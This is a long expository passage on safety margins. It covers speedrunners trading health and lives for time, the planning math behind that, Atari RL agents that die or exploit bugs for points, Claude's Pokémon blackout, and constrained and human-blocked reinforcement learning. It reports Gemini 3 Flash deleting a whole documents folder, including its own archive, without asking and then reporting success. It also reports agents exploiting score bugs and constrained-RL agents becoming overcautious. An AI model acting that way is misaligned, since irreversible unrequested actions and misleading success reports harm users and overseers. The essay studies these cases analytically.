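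With 12 points at the start, the player finishes the same plan with 3 left. Two of those points are as useless as the eleven pounds of food that adelikat left out of the wagon. If another enemy in the way did 2 damage, the fastest plan would be to run into it, even if dodging took just one extra frame. This would look reckless to an onlooker, since the player gives up two thirds of the remaining health to save a sixtieth of a second. With 10 points at the start, the player would die before finishing if they took the same hit.

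The time that a health point can save also changes during a run. Just before B, the player in the original example has 6 health points. If the player skips B, all 6 remain, and the refill, C and D can save another 14 seconds. If the player takes B, 1 point remains, and the refill and C can save another 10. Taking B therefore loses 4 seconds of later savings but saves 10 seconds immediately, so the player should take it.

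### Health left over at the finish

Remaining health is useful only if the player can still trade it for time, so after the last event 1 point is as good as 10. An optimal plan therefore often leaves the player close to death, as in the example, but not always. A player who started the invented stage with 25 points would take every hit, skip the refill and finish with 7 points, because there would be no other way to use them to save time. The calculation assumes that the player knows exactly how much damage each hit will do. When that is uncertain, the last few points are worth more.

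In some games, leftover health slows a run. Early *Castlevania* games award a bonus for health remaining at the end of a level, and counting up the bonus takes time, so the SDA Knowledge Base advises runners to get rid of spare health wherever they can do so without slowing down. A player might let an enemy hit Simon just before the exit to shorten the count.

*Eon Man* has the opposite rule. After each boss, the game refills the character's health before loading the next stage, taking 8 frames for each missing point. The player who made the TASVideos run could therefore calculate exactly how much time damage would add. An ordinary enemy does 2 damage, which adds 16 frames if it is never healed. The player takes such a hit from the second boss because it throws the character into a position from which he can attack, saving more than 16 frames. Fire does 4 damage, which would add 32 frames,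 but a health pickup restores 4 points. Early in the game, the player walks into a fire to avoid waiting for a moving platform, which is possible only because an enemy a little further on drops one of these pickups.

In *Max Payne Advance*, health returns to its maximum of 255 at the start of every level, so health left at the end of a level has no use. toca still advises finishing each fight with as much health as possible, as long as this doesn't slow the run too much. In his October 2025 work log on TASVideos, he explains that a character with little health has fewer routes through the next rooms and may have to use slow motion to avoid a fatal shot. In his first version of the run, he relied mostly on the game's automatic recovery, which slowly restores health to 80 points, but he later found that 80 was sometimes not enough.

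For the second version he paid closer attention to painkillers, which restore 48 health points each. In the third level he used one during an elevator ride so he could survive more bullets in the next room and cross it without firing a shot. This saved 8 frames and one round of ammunition. Picking up a replacement in the fourth level took 2 frames, so he saved 6 frames overall. He needed painkillers in reserve mainly for the mines in level eight, where he would dive into the explosions to gain speed.

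## Dying on purpose, by players and by game-playing agents

Players can sometimes gain by dying on purpose, even though they lose a life. Speedrunners call this death abuse, or a death warp when they do it to return to the checkpoint.

A deliberate death can also refill health, or restart moving obstacles at a better moment. A player who wants points instead of a fast time may die to repeat a high-scoring stretch of the game. AI agents playing old Atari games have also learned to sacrifice lives, usually because their objective didn't penalize losing one.

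### Dying to get back to a checkpoint

A death warp saves time when dying and reappearing is faster than walking back. In the invented level with the spikes, reappearing took 3 seconds and the walk took 20. The checkpoint also has to be somewhere the player wants to go, and the player has to keep whatever they came to collect.

In *Death Warp Skips*, a guide for speedrunners of the game *Gestalt*, Sethlon explains that a character who loses all health usually returns to the last save point the player activated, and the player keeps all experience, items and story progress. In an area called Fornax, the player has to collect three valves from different places and return to a central room after finding each one. Runners die after picking up each valve instead of walking back. This saves only a little time because the walk is not very long.

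A second area, the Scrap Sea, takes more planning. Normally the player goes deep into the area, defeats a boss called the Raider Brute, collects a new weapon ability and walks back to a hut. Runners don't activate the save points on the way in, so the one at the hut is still the last active save point, and dying straight after the boss takes them back there.

A runner who skips the save points gives up a safety margin, because an accidental death on the way to the boss would also send them back to the hut. The longer the warp, the further an early mistake sets them back. Leftover health is also a small nuisance, because a runner who beats the boss with most of it intact has to spend time losing it, just as adelikat had to wait for the family in *The Oregon Trail* to starve.

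### Dying to catch an earlier platform

Dying can save time even when the character has hardly moved. *Vertigo IL Death Abuse Time Save*, by jocloud31, describes a level called Vertigo in which spike balls and a platform move in fixed cycles. A player who gets past the spike balls on their first cycle can also catch the platform on its first cycle, which saves 4.917 seconds over waiting for the next one. This seems possible only after a death, apparently because the player can then start moving before the screen has finished fading back in.

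Dying saves 4.917 seconds, but it then takes 2.233 seconds to regain control, so the trick saves time overall only if the player dies within 4.917 − 2.233 = 2.684 seconds of starting the level. jocloud31 could easily die in under two seconds, which leaves a net saving of about three quarters of a second. The guide recommends the trick only to people racing through that one level, and warns that its timings are rough.

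### Dying to refill health

Players also die to get their health back. A death restores all of it, unlike the chicken in *Castlevania*, but the player has to repeat the stretch from the checkpoint to where the character died. Lafond extends his model of damage boosting to cover this.

In the extended model, the player has a number of lives, and some events are checkpoints. A player who dies restarts just before the last checkpoint. Each event has a death penalty, which is the time lost by dying there and replaying the stage from the checkpoint. On the last life, health must stay above zero.

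Here is a small stage built to the recipe in one of Lafond's proofs. The player has 9 health points and two lives, and meets five events in this order:

| Event | Damage | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| Boost A | 3 | 3 s |
| Boost B | 5 | 5 s |
| Boost C | 7 | 7 s |
| Checkpoint hazard | 1 | 0 s |
| Boost D | 8 | 7 s |

Dying at the checkpoint hazard loses no time, because the character reappears on the spot. Dying at boost D loses 80 seconds, so nobody would do it on purpose.

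A player who never dies can save at most 8 seconds, by taking only A and B. To survive D, a player must arrive with all 9 health points, which means skipping A, B and C and saving only 7 seconds.

A player who is willing to die can save 15 seconds. After A and B, the player has saved 8 seconds and has 1 health point left. The player then deliberately walks into the checkpoint hazard, which does 1 damage and saves no time, dies, and reappears with 9 health points. The player now skips the hazard and takes D, which saves another 7 seconds and leaves 1 health point.

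This works only for a player who reaches the hazard with exactly 1 health point. Suppose boost B did 6 damage and saved 6 seconds instead of 5. No combination of 3, 6 and 7 adds up to 8, so the player can no longer arrive with 1 point. Taking C comes closest, but it leaves 2 points, so the hazard doesn't kill the player. The best saving falls to 7 seconds, even though B now saves more time.

The second life therefore has a shadow price of 7 seconds in the original stage, because a player can save at most 15 seconds with it and 8 without it. In the altered stage its shadow price is zero. Whether a spare life is useful can depend on a single point of damage elsewhere in the stage. Some games also offer continues, which let a player carry on after losing the last life, though communities have argued about whether runs should use them.

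### Why lives make planning harder

The subset sum problem is to decide whether some of the numbers in a list add up exactly to a target, and it is NP-hard. Lafond shows how to turn any such problem into a stage like the one above. If the target is *s*, the player gets *s* + 1 health points, each number becomes a boost that does that much damage and saves that many seconds, and the final boost does *s* damage and saves *s* − 1 seconds.

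If some of the numbers add up to *s*, the player can die at the checkpoint and save 2*s* − 1 seconds in total. Otherwise, the player can save at most *s* − 1 seconds, which is less than half as much. A planning method that always found at least half of the best possible saving would therefore distinguish the two cases and solve the subset sum problem, so computer scientists do not expect a fast one to exist. Without extra lives, a fast method can get within 1% of the best plan.

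A runner with two lives who plans as if death were forbidden can use a fast method that is guaranteed to get close to half the best possible time saving. This works because each life can save at most as much time as the best plan without a death. With three lives, the guarantee drops to about a third. Lafond does not know whether any fast method can guarantee a fixed fraction however many lives the player has.

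The difficulty in these results comes from stages with enormous health values, so the results are less bad for speedrunners than they sound. Lafond also gives an exact method whose number of steps grows no faster than n² × hp² × ℓ, where n is the number of events, hp is the maximum health and ℓ is the number of lives. For 100 events, 16 health points and three lives, that product is about 7.7 million, which a computer can handle easily.

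The earlier table method recorded the most health a player could have for each amount of time saved. This one does the reverse. T(i, h, l) is the most time the player can have saved after event i, with h health points and l lives left. For an ordinary damage boost, each entry comes from the row before:

T(i, h, l) = max{ T(i − 1, h, l), T(i − 1, h + dᵢ, l) + tᵢ }

The player either skips the event or takes it, and a player who takes it must have had dᵢ more health beforehand. A checkpoint needs one more option, because the player may have arrived there by dying. For every event that could have sent the player back to the checkpoint, the method takes the most time the player could have saved by the time they reached that event with one more life and little enough health to die, then subtracts the death penalty. It fills in the whole table for the full number of lives first, then for one life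 fewer, and so on.

In the example, T(3, 1, 2) = 8, because a player who has taken A and B has 1 health point, 2 lives and 8 seconds saved. Dying at the hazard gives T(4, 9, 1) = 8. Taking D then gives T(5, 1, 1) = 8 + 7 = 15.

Lafond's model does not cover death warps. He assumes that dying never saves time by itself, and he requires the death penalty to be at least as large as the total savings between the checkpoint and the death. Without that rule, a player could die to collect the same savings twice. But a *Gestalt* player who has just beaten the Raider Brute wants to be back at the hut, so dying there saves time and the penalty is negative. The model treats a stage as a one-way list of events, in which going back to a checkpoint always loses ground, so covering death warps would require a map with return journeys.

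The trick in Vertigo doesn't fit the model either, because the model gives every event a fixed saving and the death in Vertigo changes how soon the player can catch the platform. Lafond's results are therefore about deaths that refill health, and a planner for real games would have to handle the other kinds separately.

### An agent with no lives left

In 2021, AI researchers reported that an agent playing *Montezuma's Revenge* had learned to use deaths to save time and get past obstacles. The game is difficult for AI agents because rewards are far apart. According to *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026), the first level has 24 rooms. To finish it, a player must visit at least 15 of them, collect at least three of the four keys, and keep two keys unused until the third-to-last room.

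In *First return, then explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2021) applied Go-Explore to the game. Go-Explore is a family of programs that keep an archive of the places they have reached. Each program picks a place from the archive, returns to it, explores from there and adds any new places to the archive. If it finds a better route to a place already in the archive, such as a shorter one, it replaces the old route.

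The simplest version of Go-Explore returns to an earlier point in the game by loading a saved state, much as people do when making tool-assisted speedruns. Policy-based Go-Explore instead plays its way back, using a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. That network learned to sacrifice lives to get past hazards or to return to the entrance of a room more quickly. Ecoffet and colleagues attribute this to the lack of any penalty for losing a life.

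Two years earlier, the same team's *Go-Explore* (2019) called losing a life in this game "a strict waste of time", because the character reappears where it entered the room, a place the agent has already seen. The paper contrasts this with *Pitfall*, another Atari game, where a character who enters a room from the right and soon dies reappears on the far left, beyond any hazards in the middle.

Both judgements can be right, because the two versions of the program moved around the game differently. The 2019 program could load a saved state, so it didn't need a quick way back to the door. It also ended each attempt at *Montezuma's Revenge* at the first death, so it could not have used death as a shortcut. An agent that has to walk could benefit from dying, as a speedrunner does. For example, if it died after picking up a key at the far end of a room, it would return to the entrance without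 crossing the room again.

Because it had sacrificed lives earlier, the agent frequently reached the treasure room at the end of the level with no lives in reserve. A bug in the software that researchers use to run Atari games stopped a player on their last life from reaching the next level, so the agent needed a spare life to continue. The original game did not have this bug.

The agent's training gave it little reason to avoid losing a life. The archive sorted situations by level, room, position and keys, but not by the number of lives left. If two routes to the treasure room scored the same, the shorter one would count as better, even if it used up every life.

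Future rewards also lost 1% of their value for every action the agent had to wait. At 15 actions a second, a reward one minute away counted for about a ten-thousandth of its full value. An agent trained this way would learn very little when a life wasted in an early room blocked its progress several minutes later.

Ecoffet and colleagues ended each attempt at the first death, which they say avoided the bug without making the game easier. Under that rule the agent averaged 97,728 points, compared with 4,753 for an average human player, so it did not need the sacrifices to play well. They give no score for the same agent with its lives restored and the bug fixed, so it is unclear how much the deaths would have helped.

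This was hardly specification gaming, because the researchers wanted a high score, and dying to save time would have been a reasonable way to pursue one in the original game. They blamed the bug. Premise 2 of the argument for using up a margin failed here, as it had for adelikat, because the spare life did affect the objective, through a connection that nobody had intended.

### When failed attempts cost nothing

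Ecoffet and colleagues also discuss a danger in letting a program load saved states while it searches. They imagine a robot that has to cross a busy highway, with an overpass some distance away. A program that saves its progress after every lucky step will probably find a way straight through the traffic. Because that route is shorter, it replaces the overpass route in the program's archive.

The recorded route then works only in the traffic where the program found it. Cars will be in different places the next time, and there may be no reliable way to cross on foot. A program that had to restart from the roadside in new traffic after each failure would be much more likely to learn to use the overpass.

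The overpass is a safety margin, and it looked like wasted time only because failed crossings carried no penalty in the search. Tool-assisted speedruns can rely on lucky timing because the same inputs always produce the same result. Researchers testing agents on Atari games often prevent this reliance on luck by adding "sticky actions". At each step there is a 25% chance that the game repeats the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one, so a plan that depends on perfect timing usually fails.

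### Jumping off with the enemy

In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) of the University of Freiburg found an agent that died repeatedly for points. They used evolution strategies to train neural networks on eight Atari games. In each round, they made 798 randomly altered copies of a network, had each copy play one game, and blended the changes from the 50 highest-scoring copies into the next version. The game's score was the only measure of success. Games continued after the first death because the researchers wanted to allow strategies that used several lives.

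In *Q\*bert*, the player hops between platforms while enemies give chase. One network learned to collect some points at the start and then stop trying to finish the level. It waited until an enemy was right beside it and jumped off the edge. The enemy followed and died too, which scored points, and the network did this over and over.

Accounts differ on why the agent never ran out of lives. Chrabaszcz and colleagues write that it loses a life with each jump, but that killing the enemy earns enough points for an extra one. According to a later collection of anecdotes about evolutionary algorithms, the game has a known bug and does not count the jump as a lost life.

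The agent gave up a life and regained it under the ordinary rules if the original explanation is right, but used a glitch and sacrificed nothing if the later one is. The original comes directly from the people who ran the experiment, but the later version may be a correction. Anyone with a recording could determine which is right by watching the number of lives on the screen.

Either way, dying was useful because it let the agent repeat something that earned points. An agent playing *Road Runner* died for a similar reason, to replay a level where points came easily. Neither trick would help a speedrunner, because repeating part of a game only adds time.

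The *Q\*bert* routine was also far from the best way to score. In another solution, the agent finished the first level and then hopped about in what looked like a random pattern. The platforms started to blink, the game failed to move on to the next level, and the score climbed to nearly a million. The network that found this bug could not always trigger it, and it scored poorly in 22 of 30 test games. Chrabaszcz and colleagues note that their method often got stuck on strategies that were better only than similar ones, so an agent's habit of dying is weak evidence that dying is optimal.

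Some of their agents died for no benefit. In the submarine game *Seaquest*, most training runs produced an agent that dived to the bottom of the sea and fired left and right, occasionally hitting something. It soon died because it had not learned to detect that it was running out of oxygen. Someone who had just watched the *Q\*bert* agent might mistake this for another clever sacrifice. Distinguishing the two requires knowing what the agent could have scored by staying alive.

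### Claude's blackout strategy

A language model's behavior in *Pokémon Red* in 2025 is harder to classify. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was streaming Claude 3.7 Sonnet's attempts to play the game. The player travels with a team of creatures that fight for them. If all the creatures faint, the player "blacks out" and reappears at a Pokémon Center, a kind of hospital. This is like losing a life, except that the player has unlimited lives.

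Claude had great trouble with Mt. Moon, a maze-like cave early in the game. During its third run, it deliberately let its whole team faint to get out. Engadget's *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay*, which describes how Claude had become better at trying new strategies, presents this as one of its more novel solutions. Some people who followed the stream thought instead that Claude mistakenly believed blacking out might take it somewhere other than a Pokémon Center, and that it kept returning to the idea.

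The blackout got Claude out of Mt. Moon but no closer to the other side, which is where a player entering the cave is trying to go. It could have been a sensible sacrifice if Claude had only wanted to leave, and a hopelessly lost player may do well to start again from a known place with a healthy team.

Claude's next action suggests confusion. Engadget reports that after reappearing at a nearby Pokémon Center, Claude deleted all of its notes on Mt. Moon because it believed it had made it through the cave. Deleting them made a small setback larger, and a player who had gone back on purpose for another attempt would have needed them.

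This does not prove that the false belief came first. Claude might have chosen the blackout as a way to start over and then mistaken where it was afterward. The model had trouble making sense of the game's graphics, so the project's lead developer, David Hershey, had to let it read some information directly from the game's memory. Claude wrote a paragraph of text before each button press, and the text from just before the team fainted would be the best place to look for its plan, though it would show only the reason Claude gave.

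On the available evidence, the blackout strategy is a poor example of an AI system finding an efficient sacrifice. It resembles a death warp, but a speedrunner using one knows where the character will reappear, and Sethlon's route through the Scrap Sea depends entirely on that knowledge. Claude gave up its team's health and was wrong either about where the blackout would send it or about where it had ended up.

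Later Claude models made a similar mistake without letting their Pokémon faint. When confused, several versions used Dig, a Pokémon move that takes the player straight out of a cave, and lost their progress through the cave. Stream viewers came to regard using Dig as one of the model's worst habits.

Newer models have finished these games. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro completed *Pokémon Blue*, a near-identical version of *Red*, in May 2025, with more help from the software that connected it to the game. Claude took another year to finish. Opus 4.5 spent weeks in one office building because it ignored a key card on the floor, and both it and Opus 4.6 got stuck on puzzles near the end because they could not recognise the switches.

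Claude Opus 4.7 finally finished *Pokémon Red* in May 2026. It could see the switches and was quicker to try something else when a plan was not working. It also happened to throw away the item that teaches Dig. In June 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5 had beaten *Pokémon FireRed*, a remake of the same game, with a minimal setup, working only from what it could see on the screen.

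## When keeping the margin pays

Speedrunners can give up safety margins freely because the game behaves almost the same way every time, a player who fails loses only the time needed to restart, and the leaderboard shows only each player's best attempt. If any one of these conditions is missing, keeping the margin may be the better plan.

### A trick that works one time in fifty

Suppose a trick saves 10 seconds but works only 2% of the time, and a failure ends the run. A player with one attempt will almost certainly fail, but a player who makes 100 attempts has about an 87% chance (1 − 0.98^100) of succeeding at least once. The trick therefore makes sense for a record hunter who can keep restarting, but not for a player with a single attempt.

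The record hunter also depends on the game being predictable. *Speedrunning and path integrals* (Lami, 2024) describes attempts at *Super Mario Bros.* as replays of the same scenario with limited randomness. If the trick also needed a lucky event that happens in one run in ten, it would work only 0.2% of the time, and 100 attempts would give an 18% chance of at least one success.

The time lost to restarting depends on where the trick comes in the run. A player needs 50 attempts on average to get one success. That takes about 50 minutes if the trick comes a minute into the run, and about 50 hours if it comes at the end of an hour-long game.

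In a race between two players, neither can restart. Suppose a failure costs 60 seconds but doesn't end the run. If *p* is the chance of success, the trick saves time on average only when

10*p* > 60(1 − *p*)

which means that *p* must be above 6/7, or about 86%. At 2%, the trick would lose nearly a minute on average.

This assumes that the racer wants the best average time. A racer who is five seconds behind near the finish and can't catch up any other way should try the trick even if it works only half the time. The trick loses 25 seconds on average, but losing by a minute is no worse than losing by five seconds.

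People who test AI agents also have to decide whether to count the best attempt or all of them. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) reports a test in which AI models attempted each of 507 business tasks 20 times. Kimi-K3 completed 93.89% of the tasks at least once, more than any other model, but completed only 17.60% on all 20 attempts. Claude Opus 5 completed 47.53% on all 20 attempts, the highest share of any model.

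GPT-6 Astra came fifth on average success rate, at 58.31%, but second on the share of tasks it completed all 20 times, at 46.89%. It must have been very reliable on some tasks and poor on others, because if every task had been equally hard for it, its chance of completing any given task all 20 times would have been about 1 in 50,000. A company might prefer Kimi-K3 if it can run an agent 20 times on a copy of its records and keep the best result, but not if the agent is changing the real records.

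### Marathon-safe play

Speedrunners change how they play when they have only one attempt. The best-known occasions are charity marathons, where runners play one game after another in front of an audience. *Speedrun Science* (Koziel, 2018) traces these events to 2008. The most famous series, Games Done Quick, began in 2010 with about 20 people in an organiser's mother's basement, and by 2014 each event had about 150 hours to fill.

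Kotaku Australia (2018) reported from that summer's event that runners chasing a personal best take every possible risk and restart hundreds or thousands of times. At a marathon they get one try, so the organisers ask them to use "marathon-safe" strategies.

Bobby Cruz's run of *Mega Man 9* at the event shows what the organisers are guarding against. Cruz missed a difficult slide and fell into lava, then entered the wrong stage and reached its boss without the right equipment. Either mistake would have ruined a record attempt, but Cruz recovered, finished the game and got a standing ovation. Cruz had come to entertain people and help raise money rather than to set a record.

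Some speedrunning communities write down their safer strategies. Undalevein's *Safety Strats* lists substitutes for risky tricks in the puzzle game *The Witness*, aimed at beginners and marathon runners. Many of the tricks involve solving a puzzle panel from an awkward distance, and the usual substitute is to walk up and solve it normally. For one such panel in the swamp, Undalevein advises trying the shortcut once and, if it fails, turning around and taking another route, which limits the loss while keeping some chance of the gain.

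Undalevein advises against running the 100% category at marathons. One of its glitches, Eclipse Skip, can take up to 1 hour 55 minutes when it goes badly, which is longer than playing that part of the game as intended. There is a safe alternative, but Undalevein does not recommend it to players who want a personal best.

Safe play can also involve glitches. Near the end of *The Witness*, players have to solve a set of puzzles before a piece of music finishes. Pressing the menu button at the right moment stops the music while the last puzzles are still switching on, so the player has unlimited time to solve them. Undalevein recommends this to anyone who doubts they can finish in time.

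Knowing what to do after a mistake can also serve as a reserve. In the speedrun.com thread *Marathon strats*, a runner preparing for a marathon plans to bring a map of backup treasure chests in case they miss an item. Another player advises learning how to recover from opening the wrong chest and losing a useful pair of boots.

### Losses that nobody can undo

In the race, a trick that gains *G* seconds and risks losing *L* is worth trying only when its chance of success is above *L*/(*L* + *G*). For a gain of 10 seconds and a loss of an hour, the trick must work more than 99.7% of the time. As the possible loss grows, the required chance approaches 100%.

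Many methods for training AI agents rely on trying things and recovering from mistakes. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) point out that most mathematical guarantees for learning algorithms assume every mistake is recoverable, and they study what happens without that assumption.

In one model, each action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent tries to maximise the product of those chances. An agent that takes 1,000 actions, each 99.9% safe, has only a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout. This agent needs 1,000 successes in a row, while a speedrunner chasing a record needs only one success in 100 attempts.

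The agent may ask a mentor what to do, but only a limited number of times. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in general, any algorithm must either ask constantly or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's way of acting is simple enough to learn, the agent can do almost as well as the mentor while asking less and less often. A follow-up, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), describes the basic rule: the agent acts alone in situations close to ones it has already asked about, and otherwise asks for help.

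People can't always tell which actions they can undo. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) sorts the actions of AI agents into five classes of reversibility and proposes a check that asks for approval before the less reversible ones. Restoring an edited file from a saved copy can erase a colleague's later changes. Deleting a public message doesn't make people forget it. Even an action that someone can compensate for later may do serious harm first. Loading a saved state in a video game avoids these problems because it restores everything at once.

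Asking before acting is a safety margin that looks like a waste of time whenever the answer is yes. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether AI agents know when not to act, includes a task whose instructions began with archiving a single file and ended with permanently deleting everything in a documents folder. The mismatch suggested a mistake. Google's Gemini 3 Flash deleted everything without asking, including the archive it had just made, and reported success. One example can't establish how often this happens, but a short question would have been a minor delay compared with losing the files.

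### Putting a price on the margin

Designers can discourage an optimiser from giving up a safety margin by adding a penalty for doing so to its objective. In the invented level with the spikes, the fastest route takes 33 seconds and includes a deliberate death. The fastest route without a death takes 42 seconds and requires the player to fetch the boots.

Suppose the rules add 8 seconds for every death. The route with the death then counts as 41 seconds and is still the best. With a 10-second penalty it counts as 43, so the player stays alive. The break-even penalty is 9 seconds, which is the shadow price of the spare life.

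If the level has no boots, the fastest route without a death takes 50 seconds, so a player facing the 10-second penalty goes back to sacrificing the spare life. The penalty is the same, but dying now saves more time. An optimiser will give up a safety margin whenever the gain is larger than the penalty.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the same warning about robots. If a collision carries a penalty of 100 points, a robot may still choose to collide because it expects to earn more than that elsewhere. It may also misjudge how bad the collision will be.

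A larger penalty does not always solve this. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, give an example in which no fixed penalty produces the right answer. The task is to choose a number *x* between 0 and π/2 that makes cos *x* as small as possible while keeping sin *x* at or below some limit. Cos *x* can stand for the time a plan takes, and sin *x* for how much of the safety margin it uses up.

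Suppose the limit is 0.5. The best permitted choice is *x* = π/6, which uses exactly 0.5 of the margin. With a penalty *c*, the optimiser instead minimises cos *x* + *c* sin *x*. The table compares three choices under a small and a large penalty:

| Choice | Margin used | Time | Total if *c* = 0.5 | Total if *c* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *x* = 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| *x* = π/6 | 0.5 | 0.87 | 1.12 | 1.87 |
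| *x* = π/2 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 2.00 |

The optimiser uses the whole margin and breaks the limit with the small penalty, but uses none and takes longer than necessary with the large one. Every other penalty also leads to one of these extremes, with the switch at *c* = 1. The optimiser never chooses the middle option because using the first half of the margin saves less time than using the second, so any penalty low enough to make using the first half worthwhile also makes using the second half worthwhile.

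Even when a suitable penalty exists, finding it can take many attempts. Ramirez and colleagues trained a small classifier that had to give one category an average probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 penalties, the largest about a million times the smallest, and none came within a percentage point of that target. The closest one that met it gave 74% accuracy. A method that adjusted the penalty during training met the target with 84% accuracy. They concede that a finer search would probably have found a fixed penalty that worked.

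Ramirez and colleagues also object that penalties make developers harder to hold accountable. Lowering a penalty may have the same effect as raising a stated limit on unsafe answers, but it looks like routine tuning, while anyone who reads the specification can see a change to the limit. They still recommend penalties for things that people would merely prefer to avoid.

### Forbidding the sale

Designers can make keeping a safety margin a condition of the task, rather than penalizing its loss. Reinforcement learning researchers usually formalize this as a constrained Markov decision process.

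An ordinary Markov decision process describes a task as a set of states, the actions available in each state, and a reward. It also gives the probability of each next state, which depends only on the current state and the chosen action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the aim is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward.

The constrained version keeps a second account. Each step has a cost as well as a reward, and the expected total cost must stay within a limit *d*:

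maximise E[ Σ γᵗ rₜ ] subject to E[ Σ γᵗ cₜ ] ≤ d

Here rₜ and cₜ are the reward and cost at step *t*, γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later steps count for less, and E is the average over all the ways an attempt might go.

In the level with the spikes, the cost could be 1 for a death and 0 for everything else. If the limit is zero, no time saved can justify a death, so the player has to fetch the boots, or take 50 seconds if there are none. Because the cost is never negative, an average of zero means deaths essentially never happen.

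Most research on safe reinforcement learning sets the limit on average cost above zero, which gives much weaker protection than a limit of zero. A common limit in Safety Gymnasium, a popular set of simulated robot tasks, is 25. Ninety-nine runs with no cost and one with a cost of 2,500 would meet that limit, because they average exactly 25. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) makes this point about a chemical process that must not overheat. The constraint limits the average cost over many runs but doesn't prohibit overheating in any one of them.

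Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, require a large share of runs to stay within the cost limit, rather than limiting the average cost. They estimate how often extreme costs occur by fitting a curve to the worst runs seen so far, and they report fewer violations than methods based on averages. But extreme runs are rare, so there is little data to fit, and curves that fit it equally well may disagree about the most extreme costs, as in Hansson's example of two curves that agree about typical materials but differ sevenfold about very weak ones.

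*Safe Score Matching* (2026) is stricter and requires the agent to stay within the safe region at every step. Good behaviour in other runs therefore can't make up for a disaster in one. The difficulty is then training an agent to meet this requirement.

### How training enforces a limit

The most common training method turns the constraint back into a penalty and adjusts it after each round. The penalty rises if the constrained quantity was above its limit and falls if it was below. Mathematicians call this penalty a Lagrange multiplier. At its best value, it equals the shadow price of the constraint.

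In the level with the spikes and the boots, suppose the limit is zero deaths and the penalty starts at zero and rises by 4 seconds after every round with a death. The player dies in the first three rounds, when the penalty is 0, 4 and 8 seconds. The penalty then reaches 12 seconds, above the break-even point of 9, and the player starts fetching the boots.

Now suppose the rules allow one death every two rounds on average. The penalty rises by 2 seconds after a death and falls by 2 after a round without one. When it reaches 10, the player stays alive, so it falls to 8. At 8 the player dies, so it goes back up to 10, and the pattern repeats forever. The player dies every other round, which meets the limit exactly in the long run.

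Real training is noisier, but it can swing back and forth in a similar way. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, report that existing methods produce such swings and frequent safety violations, which they attribute to sensitivity to parameter settings and a built-in delay before the penalty adjusts. They used a technique from control engineering to steady the penalty, and cut violations by up to 74%. *CSPO* (2026) describes another attempt to reduce the swings and return to safe behaviour faster.

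When the limit is zero, the cost can never be below it, so the penalty can rise but never fall. If the penalty starts too high or rises too far, the agent becomes permanently overcautious.

Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, compared 11 methods with the limit set to zero, including their own. They used seven Safety Gymnasium tasks, and for each method they measured the share of attempts with no violation at all. They also measured a "safe reward", the average score when any attempt with a violation counts as zero. These are the results for six of the methods on a task in which a simple robot has to reach a series of goals while avoiding hazards:

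| Method | Attempts with no violation | Safe reward |
|---|---|---|
| FOCOPS | 34% | 2.2 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 47% | 1.3 |
| SB-TRPO (Wagner and colleagues' method) | 68% | 1.6 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 79% | 0.09 |
| CPO | 86% | −1.3 |
| C-TRPO | 88% | −2.2 |

The methods with the fewest violations achieved almost nothing. CPO and C-TRPO scored worse than a robot that stayed still, which would have scored about zero, and they still broke the rule in more than a tenth of their attempts. On the four hardest tasks, every method broke the rule in at least 7% of its attempts.

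Wagner and colleagues explain that CPO in particular becomes so cautious because, whenever its current policy is unsafe, it ignores the reward and reduces the danger as fast as it can. If a room offers a safe way to earn a reward and a dangerous action that earns nothing, the quickest way to reduce the danger is to stop entering the room, so the agent never learns to behave safely inside it. SB-TRPO requires only part of the fastest possible reduction in danger at each step, which leaves some freedom to pursue the reward.

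Wagner and colleagues prove that an idealised version of their method reduces the cost to the lowest achievable level, which is zero if a completely safe policy exists. The practical version fell well short of this on the harder tasks, which they attribute partly to violations being too rare to learn from easily. They recommend adding further safeguards when people use the trained agent.

They also tested the other methods with a limit of 15 instead of zero. On the easier tasks, the agents used up the extra allowance and became much less safe, but scored hardly any better. An agent may treat an allowance for violations as something to use up, much as speedrunners treat health. A positive limit suits a reserve that people are willing to use, such as a robot's battery, but makes less sense for collisions with people.

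### Blocking the Road Runner

A stricter safeguard blocks the agent's forbidden actions before they take effect. *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a grid containing a goal worth 1 point and lava pits worth −200. Whenever the agent tries to step into lava, a human overseer keeps it where it is and gives it the penalty anyway, so it learns that the step is bad without falling in.

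The overseer needs to judge actions fairly accurately. Abel and colleagues prove that if the overseer's estimate of each action's value is never off by more than β, a blocking rule can always allow the best action while stopping every action that is more than 4β worse.

Some of the same researchers then tested whether blocking could let an agent learn an Atari game without causing a single catastrophe (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017, *Trial without Error*). Researchers don't normally care how often an Atari agent dies, so the team chose certain events to count as catastrophes. In *Road Runner*, where a bird flees from a coyote and collects birdseed for points, the catastrophe was losing a life on the first level.

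Agents were already known to die on purpose on the first level, even though death there should have been easy to avoid because the bird can run away. Dying at the right moment made the bird repeat part of that level, where the agent scored more than on the second level, which took a long time to master. Saunders and colleagues thought a human player would never get stuck in this habit.

The experiment had three stages:

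1. For about four and a half hours, a person watched the agent play a slowed-down game. Whenever the agent was about to do something catastrophic, the person replaced the action with a safe one, and the agent received a penalty.
2. The team used the recorded decisions to train a neural network, called the Blocker, to recognise the actions that the person would have stopped.
3. The Blocker took over from the person, and the agent trained at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

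The team set the Blocker to be overcautious, since stopping a harmless action mattered much less than missing a fatal one.

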